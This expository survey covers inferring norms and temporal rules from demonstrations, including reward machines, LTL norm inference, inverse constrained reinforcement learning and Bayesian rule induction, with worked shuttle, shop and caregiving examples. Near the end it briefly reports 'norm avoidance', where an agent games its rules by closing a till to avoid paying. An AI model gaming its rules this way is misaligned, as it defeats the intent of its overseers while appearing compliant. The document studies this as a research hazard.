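Even when tracking history would help, a reward machine needs enough memory to do it. An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of nodes, so it can't count without limit, as *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out. For example, if there were no limit on the number of trays, the machine couldn't check that a robot returned exactly as many as it took.

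*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a task. They include reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Reward machines and LTL can each express tasks that the other can't. The most expressive methods can represent everything that the methods below them can, but the researchers suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

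## Can the memory that a rule needs be learned from demonstrations?

One extra bit of memory made the shuttle's rules expressible, but a designer had to know what that bit should store. Researchers have tried two ways to learn this from demonstrations. One is to search for a logical formula that describes the rule, since the formula determines what an agent must remember to obey the rule. The other is to compare what the demonstrator does in the same state after different histories, and to infer from the differences what the demonstrator remembers.

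### From a rule to a product state

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

| Operator | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| X φ | φ holds at the next step |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds eventually, and φ holds until then |

The first of the shuttle's two rules requires that whenever *p* holds, *q* holds at the next step and *r* at the step after that. In LTL, the rule is

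$$\mathsf{G}\big(p \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(q \wedge \mathsf{X}\,r)\big)$$

A standard procedure converts any LTL formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of nodes and moves between them as each new state arrives. On the loop, this formula needs only four nodes. The automaton starts at "nothing due", and its next node depends on which stop the shuttle enters:

| Current node | Shuttle enters $s_0$ | Shuttle enters $s_1$ | Shuttle enters $s_2$ |
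| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing due | Middle due | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| Middle due | Broken | Far end due | Broken |
| Far end due | Broken | Broken | Nothing due |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A *product state* pairs the environment's state *s* with the automaton's current node *u*. The environment moves as before, and the node follows from the table:

$$P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' \text{ is the node the automaton reaches from } u \text{ on entering } s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

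A shuttle that reaches the middle from $s_0$ is in the product state ($s_1$, far end due), and one that reaches it from $s_2$ is in ($s_1$, nothing due). A Markov reward on product states can therefore treat the two arrivals differently. A penalty of 1 for entering "broken" expresses the first rule. The second rule needs more nodes that require a shuttle from $s_2$ to return to $s_0$.

Some rules can't be broken at any particular moment. A robot that must clean its room infinitely often, written G F *clean*, can always put the work off for one more step without breaking the rule. Such rules are therefore represented by *deterministic Rabin automata*, which accept an infinite run if it visits certain nodes only finitely often and certain others infinitely often.

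The rule for the caregiving robot is longer. Kasenberg and colleagues write it as

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\textit{consent} \rightarrow (\mathsf{X}\,\textit{care})\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{withdrawal}) \wedge (\textit{withdrawal} \rightarrow (\neg\mathsf{X}\,\textit{care})\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{consent})\big)$$

The statement *care* is true if the robot gave care at the previous step, so X *care* means that it gives care now. The formula is slightly stricter than the intended rule, because U requires its second part to happen eventually. If a patient consented and never changed her mind, the formula would be violated whatever the robot did. This makes no difference in the simulation, where the patient keeps sending both signals forever, but it is an easy mistake to make with a real patient.

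### Scoring a formula

Earlier researchers looked for temporal rules in records of behaviour, mostly to find out what a piece of software does. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapted the idea to agents in an MDP, where actions can have uncertain outcomes. Kasenberg and colleagues later called this approach norm inference.

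A formula is a good explanation if the demonstrator obeys it, but demonstrators slip up and environments are unreliable, so the method needs a measure of how badly a run τ breaks a formula φ. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the *violation cost*, which is the smallest discounted number of steps that one must delete from the run so that the rest obeys the formula:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N:\ \tau \setminus N\ \text{satisfies}\ \varphi}\ \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t$$

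Suppose the shuttle starts at $s_0$, wrongly turns back at the middle and then behaves correctly forever, so its run begins $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1, s_2$. Deleting the first step leaves a run that starts in the middle and breaks neither rule, at a cost of 1. Deleting the third and fourth steps would also work, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it would cost 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54, so the violation cost is the lower figure, 1. Deleting the first step of a run costs 1, but deleting a step eight steps later costs only 0.43. The measure therefore treats late violations as less serious than early ones, which is convenient mathematically but hard to justify for consent.

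To compute the cost of a policy, Kasenberg and Scheutz let the automaton ignore any new state at a cost of 1. An equation much like the one for action values then gives the lowest-cost choice at each step. They assign the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ), to any product state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied. Without this penalty, the automaton could read every state and every policy would have zero cost.

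A low violation cost doesn't show that a formula captures the demonstrator's rule, because a formula that is true of any behaviour also has a low violation cost. So the method subtracts the violation cost of a randomly acting agent from the demonstrator's. A formula scores well if the demonstrator mostly obeys it and a random agent mostly wouldn't. This excludes formulas that are true of any behaviour, just as a margin excludes the zero reward.

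The method also favors short formulas, measuring length by the number of symbols. It returns every formula that no other formula beats on both length and fit, rather than combining the two into one score with fixed weights. To find these formulas, Kasenberg and Scheutz use *genetic programming*. They keep a population of 100 formulas and swap or change parts of the best ones over 50 generations.

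### What the search found

In the first of two tests, an agent can either try to reach a good state, with a 1% chance of success at each step, or not try. Its rule is that the good state should always hold, written G *good*. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, the agent reached the good state once. When the program judged rules only by the recorded states, 18 of 20 searches returned "always false", a rule that nobody could obey. A second version judged rules by what the demonstrator's actions could be expected to achieve, and it found the right formula in all 20 searches. But some of these searches also returned a weaker rule, that the good state should hold now or at the next step. The weaker rule is longer but fits about twice as well, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

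The second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery. Its rule was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean, G((X *vacuum*) U *clean*). The search never returned this rule in 20 attempts with either kind of score, but always returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again". Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that these formulas arguably describe the robot better, because they are shorter and lead to the same behaviour.

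That is true in this room, but the two rules require different behaviour if someone else starts cleaning it. A robot with a duty to vacuum has to join in, while a robot that only needs the room to become clean can wait. As with rewards, the demonstrations fit both rules, and the learner chooses between them by preferring short formulas.

The search was also slow. With 77 states and five actions, the version that scores actions took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that a Markov reward could express the rule in both tests and that IRL would probably have found it faster. The tests show that the search can work, but not that it can recover a rule that a Markov reward cannot express.

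### Inferring norms where there are none

The 2018 comparison by Kasenberg and colleagues also did not test this. They ran IRL on a demonstrator who followed the consent rule, and norm inference on demonstrators who followed no rule.

The demonstrators in the second experiment moved around a 4-by-4 grid, with a 20% chance of slipping in a wrong direction. In each of 50 trials, the researchers drew a random reward for every cell and recorded 30 runs of 30 steps by an agent that maximised this reward. Norm inference then searched for formulas about which cells the agent should be in. A second agent planned to obey each formula the search returned, and the researchers compared its average reward with the demonstrator's.

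In many trials the two were close, although the paper shows this only in a scatter plot. One likely reason is that the task suits simple rules. An agent with fixed rewards for 16 cells often does best by going to a valuable cell and staying as close to it as possible. "Always be in that cell" is a two-symbol formula, and an agent that tries to minimise the formula's violation cost will do almost the same thing.

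Kasenberg and colleagues connect the result to the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting an object's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A norm can be a useful description of an agent that doesn't follow any norm, so an observer who finds a well-fitting norm can't conclude that the demonstrator was following it.

Kasenberg and colleagues don't report trying to recover the consent rule with norm inference. They write that the method could find it in principle, but that it would take a long time because the rule is complex. By their way of counting, the rule has 15 symbols. With three basic statements, more than ten trillion formulas of that length begin with "always", though many are equivalent. A search that runs for 50 generations with 100 formulas in each examines about 5,000 formulas.

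A faster search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and others works only for rules that an observer can check within a fixed number of steps. The consent rule can't be checked that way, because a patient can wait any length of time between signals.

### Inferring the memory from differences in behaviour

Another line of research replaces the formula with a reward machine. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) showed that a program could learn such machines from experience, without a person writing them. Topper and colleagues later inferred them from an expert's behaviour.

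In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) prove how much of a reward machine an observer can learn without seeing its rewards or nodes. In one of their examples, a robot patrols four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid, in the order A, B, C, D. Its best direction depends on which room comes next, and the robot's cell alone doesn't determine that.

The observer knows the transition probabilities and a *label* for each cell, here the name of its room. She assumes that the demonstrator follows the entropy model, with choices that depend on the state and on the node of an unknown reward machine. The method has five steps:

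1. For each state and each history of labels that can lead to it, record how often the demonstrator takes each action.
2. List all pairs of histories after which the demonstrator acts differently in the same state. The two histories in a pair must lead to different nodes, because otherwise the demonstrator would act in the same way after both.
3. Ask a logic solver for a machine with one node that keeps all these pairs apart. If there is none, try two nodes, then three, and so on.
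4. Form the product states for that machine, and give each one the action frequencies from step 1.
5. Run ordinary IRL on the product states, allowing only rewards that depend on the node and the next label.

The three-state loop shows how the second and third steps work. Suppose each stop has its own label and the shuttle always starts from $s_0$. After the history $s_0, s_1$, the demonstrator goes on to $s_2$, but after $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_1$, it turns towards $s_0$. Both histories end at $s_1$ but are followed by different moves, so they must lead to different nodes, which rules out a machine with one node.

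With two nodes and three labels, there are 64 ways to connect the nodes. Twelve of them fit a demonstrator that never makes a mistake. These include the misleading memory from the earlier example, which tracks only whether the current visit to $s_1$ is odd or even.

If the demonstrator occasionally makes a mistake, only four of the 64 machines still fit, and all four record which end the shuttle visited last. A wrong turn produces the history $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1$, in which the second visit to the middle comes from $s_0$. The demonstrator then usually goes on to $s_2$, which doesn't fit a machine that counts visits. Under the entropy model every action has some chance of occurring, so every possible history eventually appears in the demonstrations, and a noisy demonstrator reveals more about the memory than a perfect one, as it does about rewards.

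### How much history is enough?

The observer can't record histories of unlimited length, so she needs to know when to stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

$$\ell^* = |S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

are always sufficient, where |*S*| is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes.

When the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side, the state, the true node and the candidate's node can form at most $\ell^*$ combinations. A longer history must therefore repeat a combination, and deleting the steps between the two occurrences doesn't change where the history ends. So if a long pair of histories shows that the candidate is wrong, a pair no longer than $\ell^*$ does too.

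For the patrol, with 16 cells and at most four nodes, the sufficient length is 16 × 4² = 256. Nobody could record behaviour after every possible history of that length, but histories of length six were enough. The solver found six machines that fit, and they differed only in their node names.

An observer can recognise this without knowing the true machine. If the true machine has at most four nodes, it must be among the solutions, so if the solutions differ only in naming, longer histories cannot narrow them further. This depends on the limit of four being right. If the demonstrator's machine had a fifth node that mattered only after a long history, the observer could stop early with the wrong machine and have no sign of the error.

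The amount of memory needed also depends on the layout of the environment. When the researchers put a hallway between the rooms, the robot needed more steps to get from one to the next, and they used histories of length nine.

The researchers also give the solver an optional hint that, after the first step in a room, staying longer never changes the node. In the patrol, this reduced the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solver still found the right machine. The hint suits tasks where only the order of events matters, but it would be wrong for a rule such as "leave after two steps in the room".

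### When success and failure look alike

In another example, a robot has to stack three blocks in arrangement *a* and then in arrangement *b*, and is forbidden to pass through arrangement *d*. The true machine has four nodes. Two represent the stages before and after the robot builds *a*. If the robot then reaches *b*, it enters a success node and gets a reward of 1 at every step after that. If it passes through *d*, it gets 0.2 once, enters a failure node and never gets any reward again.

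In both final nodes, the robot's actions don't affect its reward, so it moves blocks at random. An observer therefore sees the same behaviour after "*a*, then *b*" as after "*a*, then *d*, then *b*". With histories of length eight and up to four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. With only three nodes allowed, it found one, apart from renaming the nodes.

The method tries smaller machines first, so it would return the three-node machine, although the true machine has four nodes. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a machine that predicts the same behaviour after every history. Shehab and colleagues call such machines *policy-equivalent*.

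The smaller machine can still discourage the robot from passing through *d*. The true machine involves three kinds of behaviour: working towards *a*, working towards *b* and moving at random. A three-node machine that fits must use one node for each, so success and failure have to share a node. But the rewards for entering that node can differ. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. The smaller machine can therefore give a reward of 10 for reaching *b*, 0.2 for passing through *d*, and nothing afterwards. Every earlier choice then has the same value as under the true machine, so a robot with the smaller machine avoids *d* exactly as often as the demonstrator did.

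By this calculation, the prohibition remains as a difference in reward, but the machine no longer records whether the robot obeyed it. That would matter if the robot were later given a job that depends on its record, such as calling an inspector if the stack ever passed through *d*. The three-node machine has no node to attach that duty to, and a designer can't tell from the demonstrations where to add one.

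Even the true machine does not strictly prohibit passing through *d*, which earns a reward of 0.2. If *b* became impossible because two blocks had stuck together, the robot would prefer passing through *d* to working for no reward. So the demonstrations can be consistent with "never pass through *d*" even though the reward behind them only makes *d* a poor substitute for *b*.

### Learning the labels too

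The method so far needs someone to label the states, and a missing label can hide the rule. If nobody had marked arrangement *d* as different from the ordinary ones, no machine could have reacted to it. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the solver must find the labels as well as the machine. It compares histories of states instead of labels, and searches for a way of grouping the states and connecting the nodes that keeps all the differing pairs apart. The sufficient length is the same as before.

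In one test, a warehouse robot must repeatedly carry goods from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell on a 4-by-4 grid and avoid a four-cell danger zone. With histories of length nine, the method grouped the cells correctly and gave the danger zone its own label. It found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of nodes and labels.

The prohibition showed more clearly here than in the block-stacking task. A plausible reason is that the warehouse job never ends. A robot that stays out of the danger zone carries goods forever, so its behaviour never comes to match that of a robot whose actions no longer matter.

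Learning without labels requires many more histories. In the patrol task, histories of length nine produced about 414 million pairs. Shehab and colleagues therefore also let the observer choose which histories to ask about. She starts with short histories and a sample of the machines that fit them. Then she looks for a pair of longer histories that lead to the same node in about half of the sampled machines and to different nodes in the other half. If the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories, the machines that send both to the same node are wrong. If the demonstrator acts the same way, she can't exclude any machines, because different nodes can lead to the same behaviour.

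| Patrol task without labels | All histories | Chosen histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest length | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs stored | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total computing time | About 2 hours | About 1 hour |

The active method, with its larger sample, started with 1,152 candidates at length six. By length 13, it had narrowed them down to the true machine, apart from names, in 96.6% of 30 trials. An observer who picked pairs at random still had 378 candidates on average.

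These are small grids, and the method assumes that the observer can choose any history and find out exactly how the demonstrator would behave after it. An observer can run any history on a simulated robot, but to study a nurse she would have to arrange for a patient to consent, withdraw and consent again many times, and record what the nurse does each time. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and not yet a complete practical solution.

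### More memory, more explanations

Methods like these remove the limit on what a reward can express, at least for rules that need only a fixed amount of memory. They do so by adding possible explanations of the behaviour, most of which are wrong. With four labels, there is only one way to connect a machine with a single node, but there are about 4.3 billion ways to connect four nodes and about 95 trillion ways to connect five. Each machine that fits the demonstrations also has its own set of feasible rewards, because the last step uses ordinary IRL, which leaves the usual shaping ambiguity.

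Preferring the smallest machine or the shortest formula makes the search manageable, but it is another selection rule, which the demonstrations can't confirm. This preference replaced the duty to vacuum with a simpler rule about clean rooms and merged success and failure in the block-stacking task.

The logic solver needs exact action probabilities because it treats every difference in behaviour as proof that two histories lead to different nodes. In a limited record, action frequencies also differ by chance. If an observer compared 100,000 pairs of histories that lead to the same node, using a test with a 1% false alarm rate, about 1,000 pairs would seem to differ. A single such pair is enough to exclude the true machine, so the solver would have to return a larger one with extra nodes to account for chance differences.

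The original version of the 2025 paper leaves this problem to future work. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), includes data from experiments with mice and, according to the 2026 paper, a way to allow for estimation errors.

Even the right machine, learned from unlimited data, doesn't show why the demonstrator needs a memory. Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons in the 2026 paper. An agent may need to remember its progress on a task, or it may need to remember evidence about something it can't currently see. Their method is meant for the first, but the caregiving robot could be an example of either. The robot may be following a rule under which the patient's last signal determines what it may do. Or it may aim to give care when the patient wants it, and use her last signal as the best available evidence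 of what she wants.

The two aims can lead to different actions when a patient seems to have changed her mind but hasn't signalled. A robot that follows the rule about signals would carry on, while one that aims to follow her wishes might stop and ask. In the simulation, the patient's wishes never change without a signal, so demonstrations recorded there fit both aims equally well, however much of the history the observer keeps.

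## What can demonstrations teach a machine about norms?

A customer visits the same shop every week, picks up what she wants, pays at the till and leaves. A machine that watches her for a year never sees her leave without paying. She might have any of these reasons:

- *Preference*: she likes chatting to the cashier.
- *Fear of a penalty*: she thinks the shop would catch her.
- *Habit*: she walks to the till without thinking about it.
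- *Norm*: she accepts that customers have to pay for what they take.

All four fit her visits so far, but they predict different behaviour in other circumstances:

| What happens | Preference | Fear | Habit | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cameras are off | Pays | Leaves without paying | Pays | Pays |
| A machine replaces the cashier | Leaves without paying | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The goods are free today | Goes to the till | Leaves | Goes to the till | Leaves |
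| She finds an unpaid item in her bag at home | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Goes back and apologises |
| Another customer leaves without paying | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind | Disapproves |
| Someone asks why she pays | "I like the chat" | "I'd get caught" | "I always do" | "You have to pay for things" |

Real people don't always fit this pattern. A frightened customer might apologise to avoid trouble, and someone who accepts the norm may still steal when tempted. An IRL program could use the first three rows, which are choices in changed environments, but it would usually miss the last three. An apology is also behaviour, but a model can't represent it if its only actions are taking, paying and leaving.

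One customer also can't show that a norm exists, because a norm belongs to a group. *Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2022) describes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a social rule exists when enough members of a group regularly behave in a certain way and enough of them take an attitude of acceptance towards that pattern. Hart's account doesn't require sanctions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* points out that people may follow the law for reasons unrelated to sanctions.

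Why the customer pays is therefore a separate question from whether the norm exists. The shop can have a norm of paying even if she pays only because she is afraid of the cameras. A machine that does its own shopping mainly needs to learn the norm, while one that acts on her behalf also needs to learn what she cares about.

### Learning from a shoplifter

Arnold and colleagues use the example of a shop to show how a machine could learn the wrong lesson. A trinket is worth 60 to an agent and costs 30, so buying it is worth 30. An agent caught stealing it loses 100. If the chance of being caught is *c*, stealing is worth 60 − 100*c*, so an agent that cares only about these amounts steals whenever *c* is below 30%. An IRL program trained on this agent's behaviour would learn to shoplift.

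They acknowledge that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem. They object to IRL in particular because its opacity makes the machine hard to correct afterwards, for example by talking to it.

A machine with the right reward function would have learned to do more than copy the theft. In a shop where *c* is 50%, stealing is worth only 10, so the machine would pay. But it would pay for the same reasons the thief would, and it would go back to stealing when the guard went home.

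With the same numbers, paying is evidence of honesty only when stealing would be worth more. Suppose the customer pays in a shop where *c* is 10%. Stealing would be worth 50 and paying is worth 30, so something other than the fine must be worth at least 20 to her. In a shop where *c* is 50%, even a thief would pay, so a year of watching her there would give no evidence of honesty. This test assumes that she knows how well the shop is guarded. If she wrongly believes that *c* is 50% everywhere, an observer will mistake her fear of the fine for honesty.

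### Giving an account of an action

Arnold and colleagues argue that ethical conduct involves four things that a record of behaviour doesn't contain. They illustrate them with someone opening a fire hydrant:

- *Intentions*: other people interpret the action, and coordinate with it, according to what she means to do.
- *Reasons*: she may want water to come out, to put out a fire or to save a house.
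- *Norms*: putting out the fire may conflict with limits on water use during a drought.
- *Counterfactuals*: people judge her partly by what else she could have done, and by what she would have done if there had been no fire.

They want a machine to be able to explain itself in these terms and to accept correction while it is acting. Someone who asks a robot why it is standing in a queue may want to hear that it needs a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A description of its training examples would not answer the question. Two actions can also look different but follow the same norm, as when one person calls a nurse for a patient in pain and another holds the patient's hand.

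IRL can partly handle counterfactuals, because a machine with a reward function can calculate what it would do if there were no fire. But reward functions that fit the same behaviour can give different answers, as they did when the corridor gained new exits, so the machine's answer is only as reliable as the rule that selected its reward function. IRL is less useful for giving reasons, since "Paying is worth an extra 20" predicts the customer's choices but wouldn't explain to a child why she should pay.

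Other evidence can supply some of what demonstrations leave out. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine could infer some of a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. If a customer hands back extra change because she values honesty, a machine might predict that she would pay at an unattended farm stall, even if it has never seen her at one.

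Arnold and colleagues also point out that people who obey a prohibition never show what breaking it looks like. They grant that IRL generalises well to unseen situations, but the machine can't choose which situations it observes. Norms exist partly so that nobody has to try forbidden actions to find out that they are bad. But a missing action can be evidence of a prohibition if the demonstrator had something to gain from taking it.

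### Separating a goal from a prohibition

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* makes use of such missing actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring the implicit constraints that experts obey from their demonstrations. The usual model is that the demonstrator solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

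Here *r* is her goal, *c* measures how far an action violates the constraint, and *d* is the most violation she allows herself. If *c* is never negative and *d* is zero, the constraint is a strict prohibition. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes that the observer knows *r* and has to find only *c*.

Separating constraints from goals is useful because a machine with a different goal can obey the same constraint. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) recommends inferring constraints first and then learning safe behaviour, rather than just imitating the expert.

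*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the maximum-entropy model of paths to this problem:

1. Calculate how probable each path would be for someone who pursued the known goal without constraints.
2. Among the candidate prohibitions that no demonstration breaks, add the one that rules out the most probability.
3. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining paths and repeat until another prohibition would improve the fit very little.

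The paper tests the method on simulated data and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. In the trinket shop, suppose a customer can buy, steal or leave empty-handed, and the model multiplies each return by 0.1 before taking the exponential. The observer then sees her buy the trinket ten times:

| Chance of being caught | Probability of buying, no prohibition | Probability of buying, theft prohibited | How much more probable the prohibition makes ten purchases |
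| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 95% | About 1.1 billion times |
| 50% | 84% | 95% | About 3.4 times |

When a demonstrator obeys a rule they would gain by breaking, their behaviour is strong evidence of the rule. A prohibition that nobody is tempted to break is hard to learn from demonstrations, because obeying it provides almost no evidence that it exists.

The method needs its stopping rule because forbidding any action the customer never takes improves the fit. After 100 purchases, adding a second prohibition against leaving the shop empty-handed would raise the probability of the record by a further factor of about 130. Without a good stopping rule, the program could conclude that everyone who enters must buy something.

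Several ambiguities remain even with a perfect record. Doubling both *c* and *d* gives the same constraint. "Don't leave with unpaid goods" and "don't leave with an unpaid trinket" fit the record equally well if the shop sells only trinkets. A large penalty can also look like a prohibition. If the customer's dislike of theft lowers her reward by 100, stealing is worth −50 to her in the badly guarded shop, and she will almost never do it. But she would steal a medicine if it were worth enough to her, whereas a customer with a strict prohibition would not.

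In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) estimate a probability distribution over candidate constraints instead of picking one. This at least shows the user where more than one constraint fits the demonstrations. But if the assumed goal is wrong, the distribution will be wrong too. If the goal is unknown, the observer has to infer both the goal and the constraint from the same behaviour, and many combinations fit.

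### What people with different goals have in common

Watching many people can help, because their goals differ more than their norms do. Customers buy different things, but nearly all pay. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this to reply to Arnold and colleagues. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. Their method penalises a learning machine for favouring an action that people almost never take, and rewards it for moving towards one that people nearly always take.

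In one test, a robot had to cross a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room contained 16 babies, five of them crying, and the robot's own reward depended only on the milk and the number of steps. With the extra rewards and penalties, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones than the simulated people did.

Wu and Lin's simulated people walked at random, except that they were programmed to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones 95% of the time, so the ethical rules were the only pattern in their behaviour. Real crowds share many patterns that aren't norms. For example, customers almost never walk backwards through a shop, and Wu and Lin's method might treat doing so as unethical.

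Wu and Lin also say that their method can handle temporal rules if it keeps updating its record of what people do in each state. This would help when people abandon an old norm, but not on the three-state loop, where the correct action at the middle stop changes on every visit although the norm stays the same.

### Inferring a shared set of norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, model a newcomer who assumes that the people around her pursue their own interests but also share a set of norms. When someone passes up an advantage, she takes this as evidence of a norm.

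Suppose people walking past a neighbour's apple tree would take an apple 80% of the time if there were no norm against it, and 5% of the time if there were. Each time a newcomer sees someone leave the apples alone, her odds that the norm exists are multiplied by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If she starts out 5% sure of the norm, three such observations raise her confidence to about 85%.

The newcomer has to predict what people would do without the norm, so she needs a good idea of what they want. If she assumes the neighbours like apples and they don't, she will infer a norm that doesn't exist.

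In the simulation, agents collect apples that grow back more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One forbids taking apples from someone else's territory, and another requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty. The learner chooses among 68 candidate norms.

By step 300, the learner had assigned at least 95% probability to 83% of the real norms on average. Methods that learn by trial and error without a model of the environment need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the learner rated that probable were real. In one case it inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the experienced agents never let the river get that dirty and so never moved in those conditions. It also tended to accept overlapping versions of a rule, because it judged each candidate separately,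 without checking whether another rule already explained the same evidence.

The learner also missed some norms. One norm required a farmer to pay a cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner and often failed to catch up. The learner's confidence in this norm reached only 0.4 on average, because it could not distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that had no obligation.

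Many of these norms are temporal rules, such as the cleaner's deadline, and the agents handle them by keeping a list of obligations they haven't yet met. The 68 candidate norms determine what goes on the list. This approach requires anticipating what the agents will need to remember, which is easier in a game with apples and a river than in a human society.

In another experiment, three learners started with no shared norms. They tried out possible ones, watched each other and agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. This suggests that a mistaken inference can become true, because if enough learners wrongly infer that a norm exists and start to follow it, newcomers will see real obedience.

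Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan didn't test sanctions, but they note that a sanction can show that a norm exists as well as motivate people to obey it. In the shop, a machine might learn more from one customer shouting "Hey, you haven't paid!" than from a hundred ordinary purchases.

### Written and unwritten norms

Some norms are already written down, so a machine doesn't have to infer them. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine written norms, which the machine must obey, with unwritten ones that it learns from data and may break at a cost. The cost works through a *reputation* *w* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the machine's positive rewards and makes its negative ones worse:

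$$w_{t+1} = \min\big\{\,w_t + \alpha\,(e^{w_t}-1) + 0.001,\ \delta_t\,\big\}$$

The number $\delta_t$ is 1 if the latest action follows all the norms and lower if it doesn't. A violation therefore lowers the machine's reputation immediately, and good behaviour restores it slowly at first. A larger α speeds up this recovery.

They tested the method on a simulated road junction. The written norms were the speed limit and the duty to give way, and the unwritten ones were the speeds that simulated human drivers tended to choose at each point.

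| Norms given to the machine | Steps to cross | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written and unwritten | About 225 | Waits and drives much like the simulated drivers |
| Written only | About 150 | Legal, but accelerates very abruptly |
| Unwritten only | About 160 | Accelerates normally, then crosses without stopping |
| Simulated drivers, for comparison | 217 to 225 | Wait at the junction |

The machine with only unwritten norms also broke the speed limit, as some of the drivers had. This is a milder version of the shoplifting problem. Its failure to stop had a different cause. The drivers did stop, and the machine had learned this, but its objective favoured doing something else.

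How much an unwritten norm matters depends on α, which the designer chooses. In a smaller example, a robot could go around a lawn or break an unwritten norm by walking across it. When the robot's reputation recovered in four steps, the shortest route across the lawn was worth 86 and going around was worth 67. When recovery took nine steps, the same route across was worth −8. Varys and colleagues suggest lowering α until the acceptable policy becomes the best one, but to do this the designer must already know which policy is acceptable.

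Reputation is part of the state, so the method does add some memory. But reputation records how well the machine has behaved recently, not what it did, so it wouldn't show which end the shuttle had come from when it was at the middle of the loop.

Written norms have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. In the doctoral dissertation *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes a pipeline in which advisers supervise a learning agent by weighing arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. The advisers can represent different stakeholders, who may disagree. A separate algorithm extracts the arguments behind their decisions, so nobody has to write them all by hand.

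Alcaraz also warns of *norm avoidance*, in which a machine games the norms it is supposed to follow. For example, a machine that must pay unless the till is closed might close the till to avoid paying. It would break no written rule, and a record of only closed tills and unpaid goods would look like a series of legitimate exceptions. An observer would need to know why the till was closed, and Arnold and colleagues say behaviour alone leaves out this kind of intention.

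### Rules given in words

A person can often state a rule that would be hard to infer from her behaviour. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), designers give a robot the norms of a store and reward it for following them. A separate program stores the robot's history to check whether it acted in the right order, and the robot's inputs include which actions it has already taken.

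Translating a rule from words into a formal version can still introduce errors. In words, the rule is that a buyer must pay for an object before leaving with it. The store's basic formal version requires the buyer to pick up the right goods before paying and to pay at the till, but it has no condition about leaving.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate an instruction into a reward machine, the kind of automaton that earlier methods had to infer from behaviour. A second model, which interprets images, identifies what is happening in each picture the agent receives. One instruction was to pick up a red ball, then a blue one, then a green one, but never a box. The word "then" makes it explicit that the reward machine must keep track of which ball the agent picked up most recently.

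The generated machine matched an expert's version in 114 of 120 cases, with ten attempts at each of 12 tasks. However, the researchers trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so the agents' success rates don't include translation errors. The agents succeeded 95 to 100% of the time in a simple grid world and 53 to 98% of the time in robot manipulation. The lowest rate, 53%, was for closing and locking a drawer and a window. It rose to 97% when the agent received correct labels, so the main difficulty was seeing whether things were closed.

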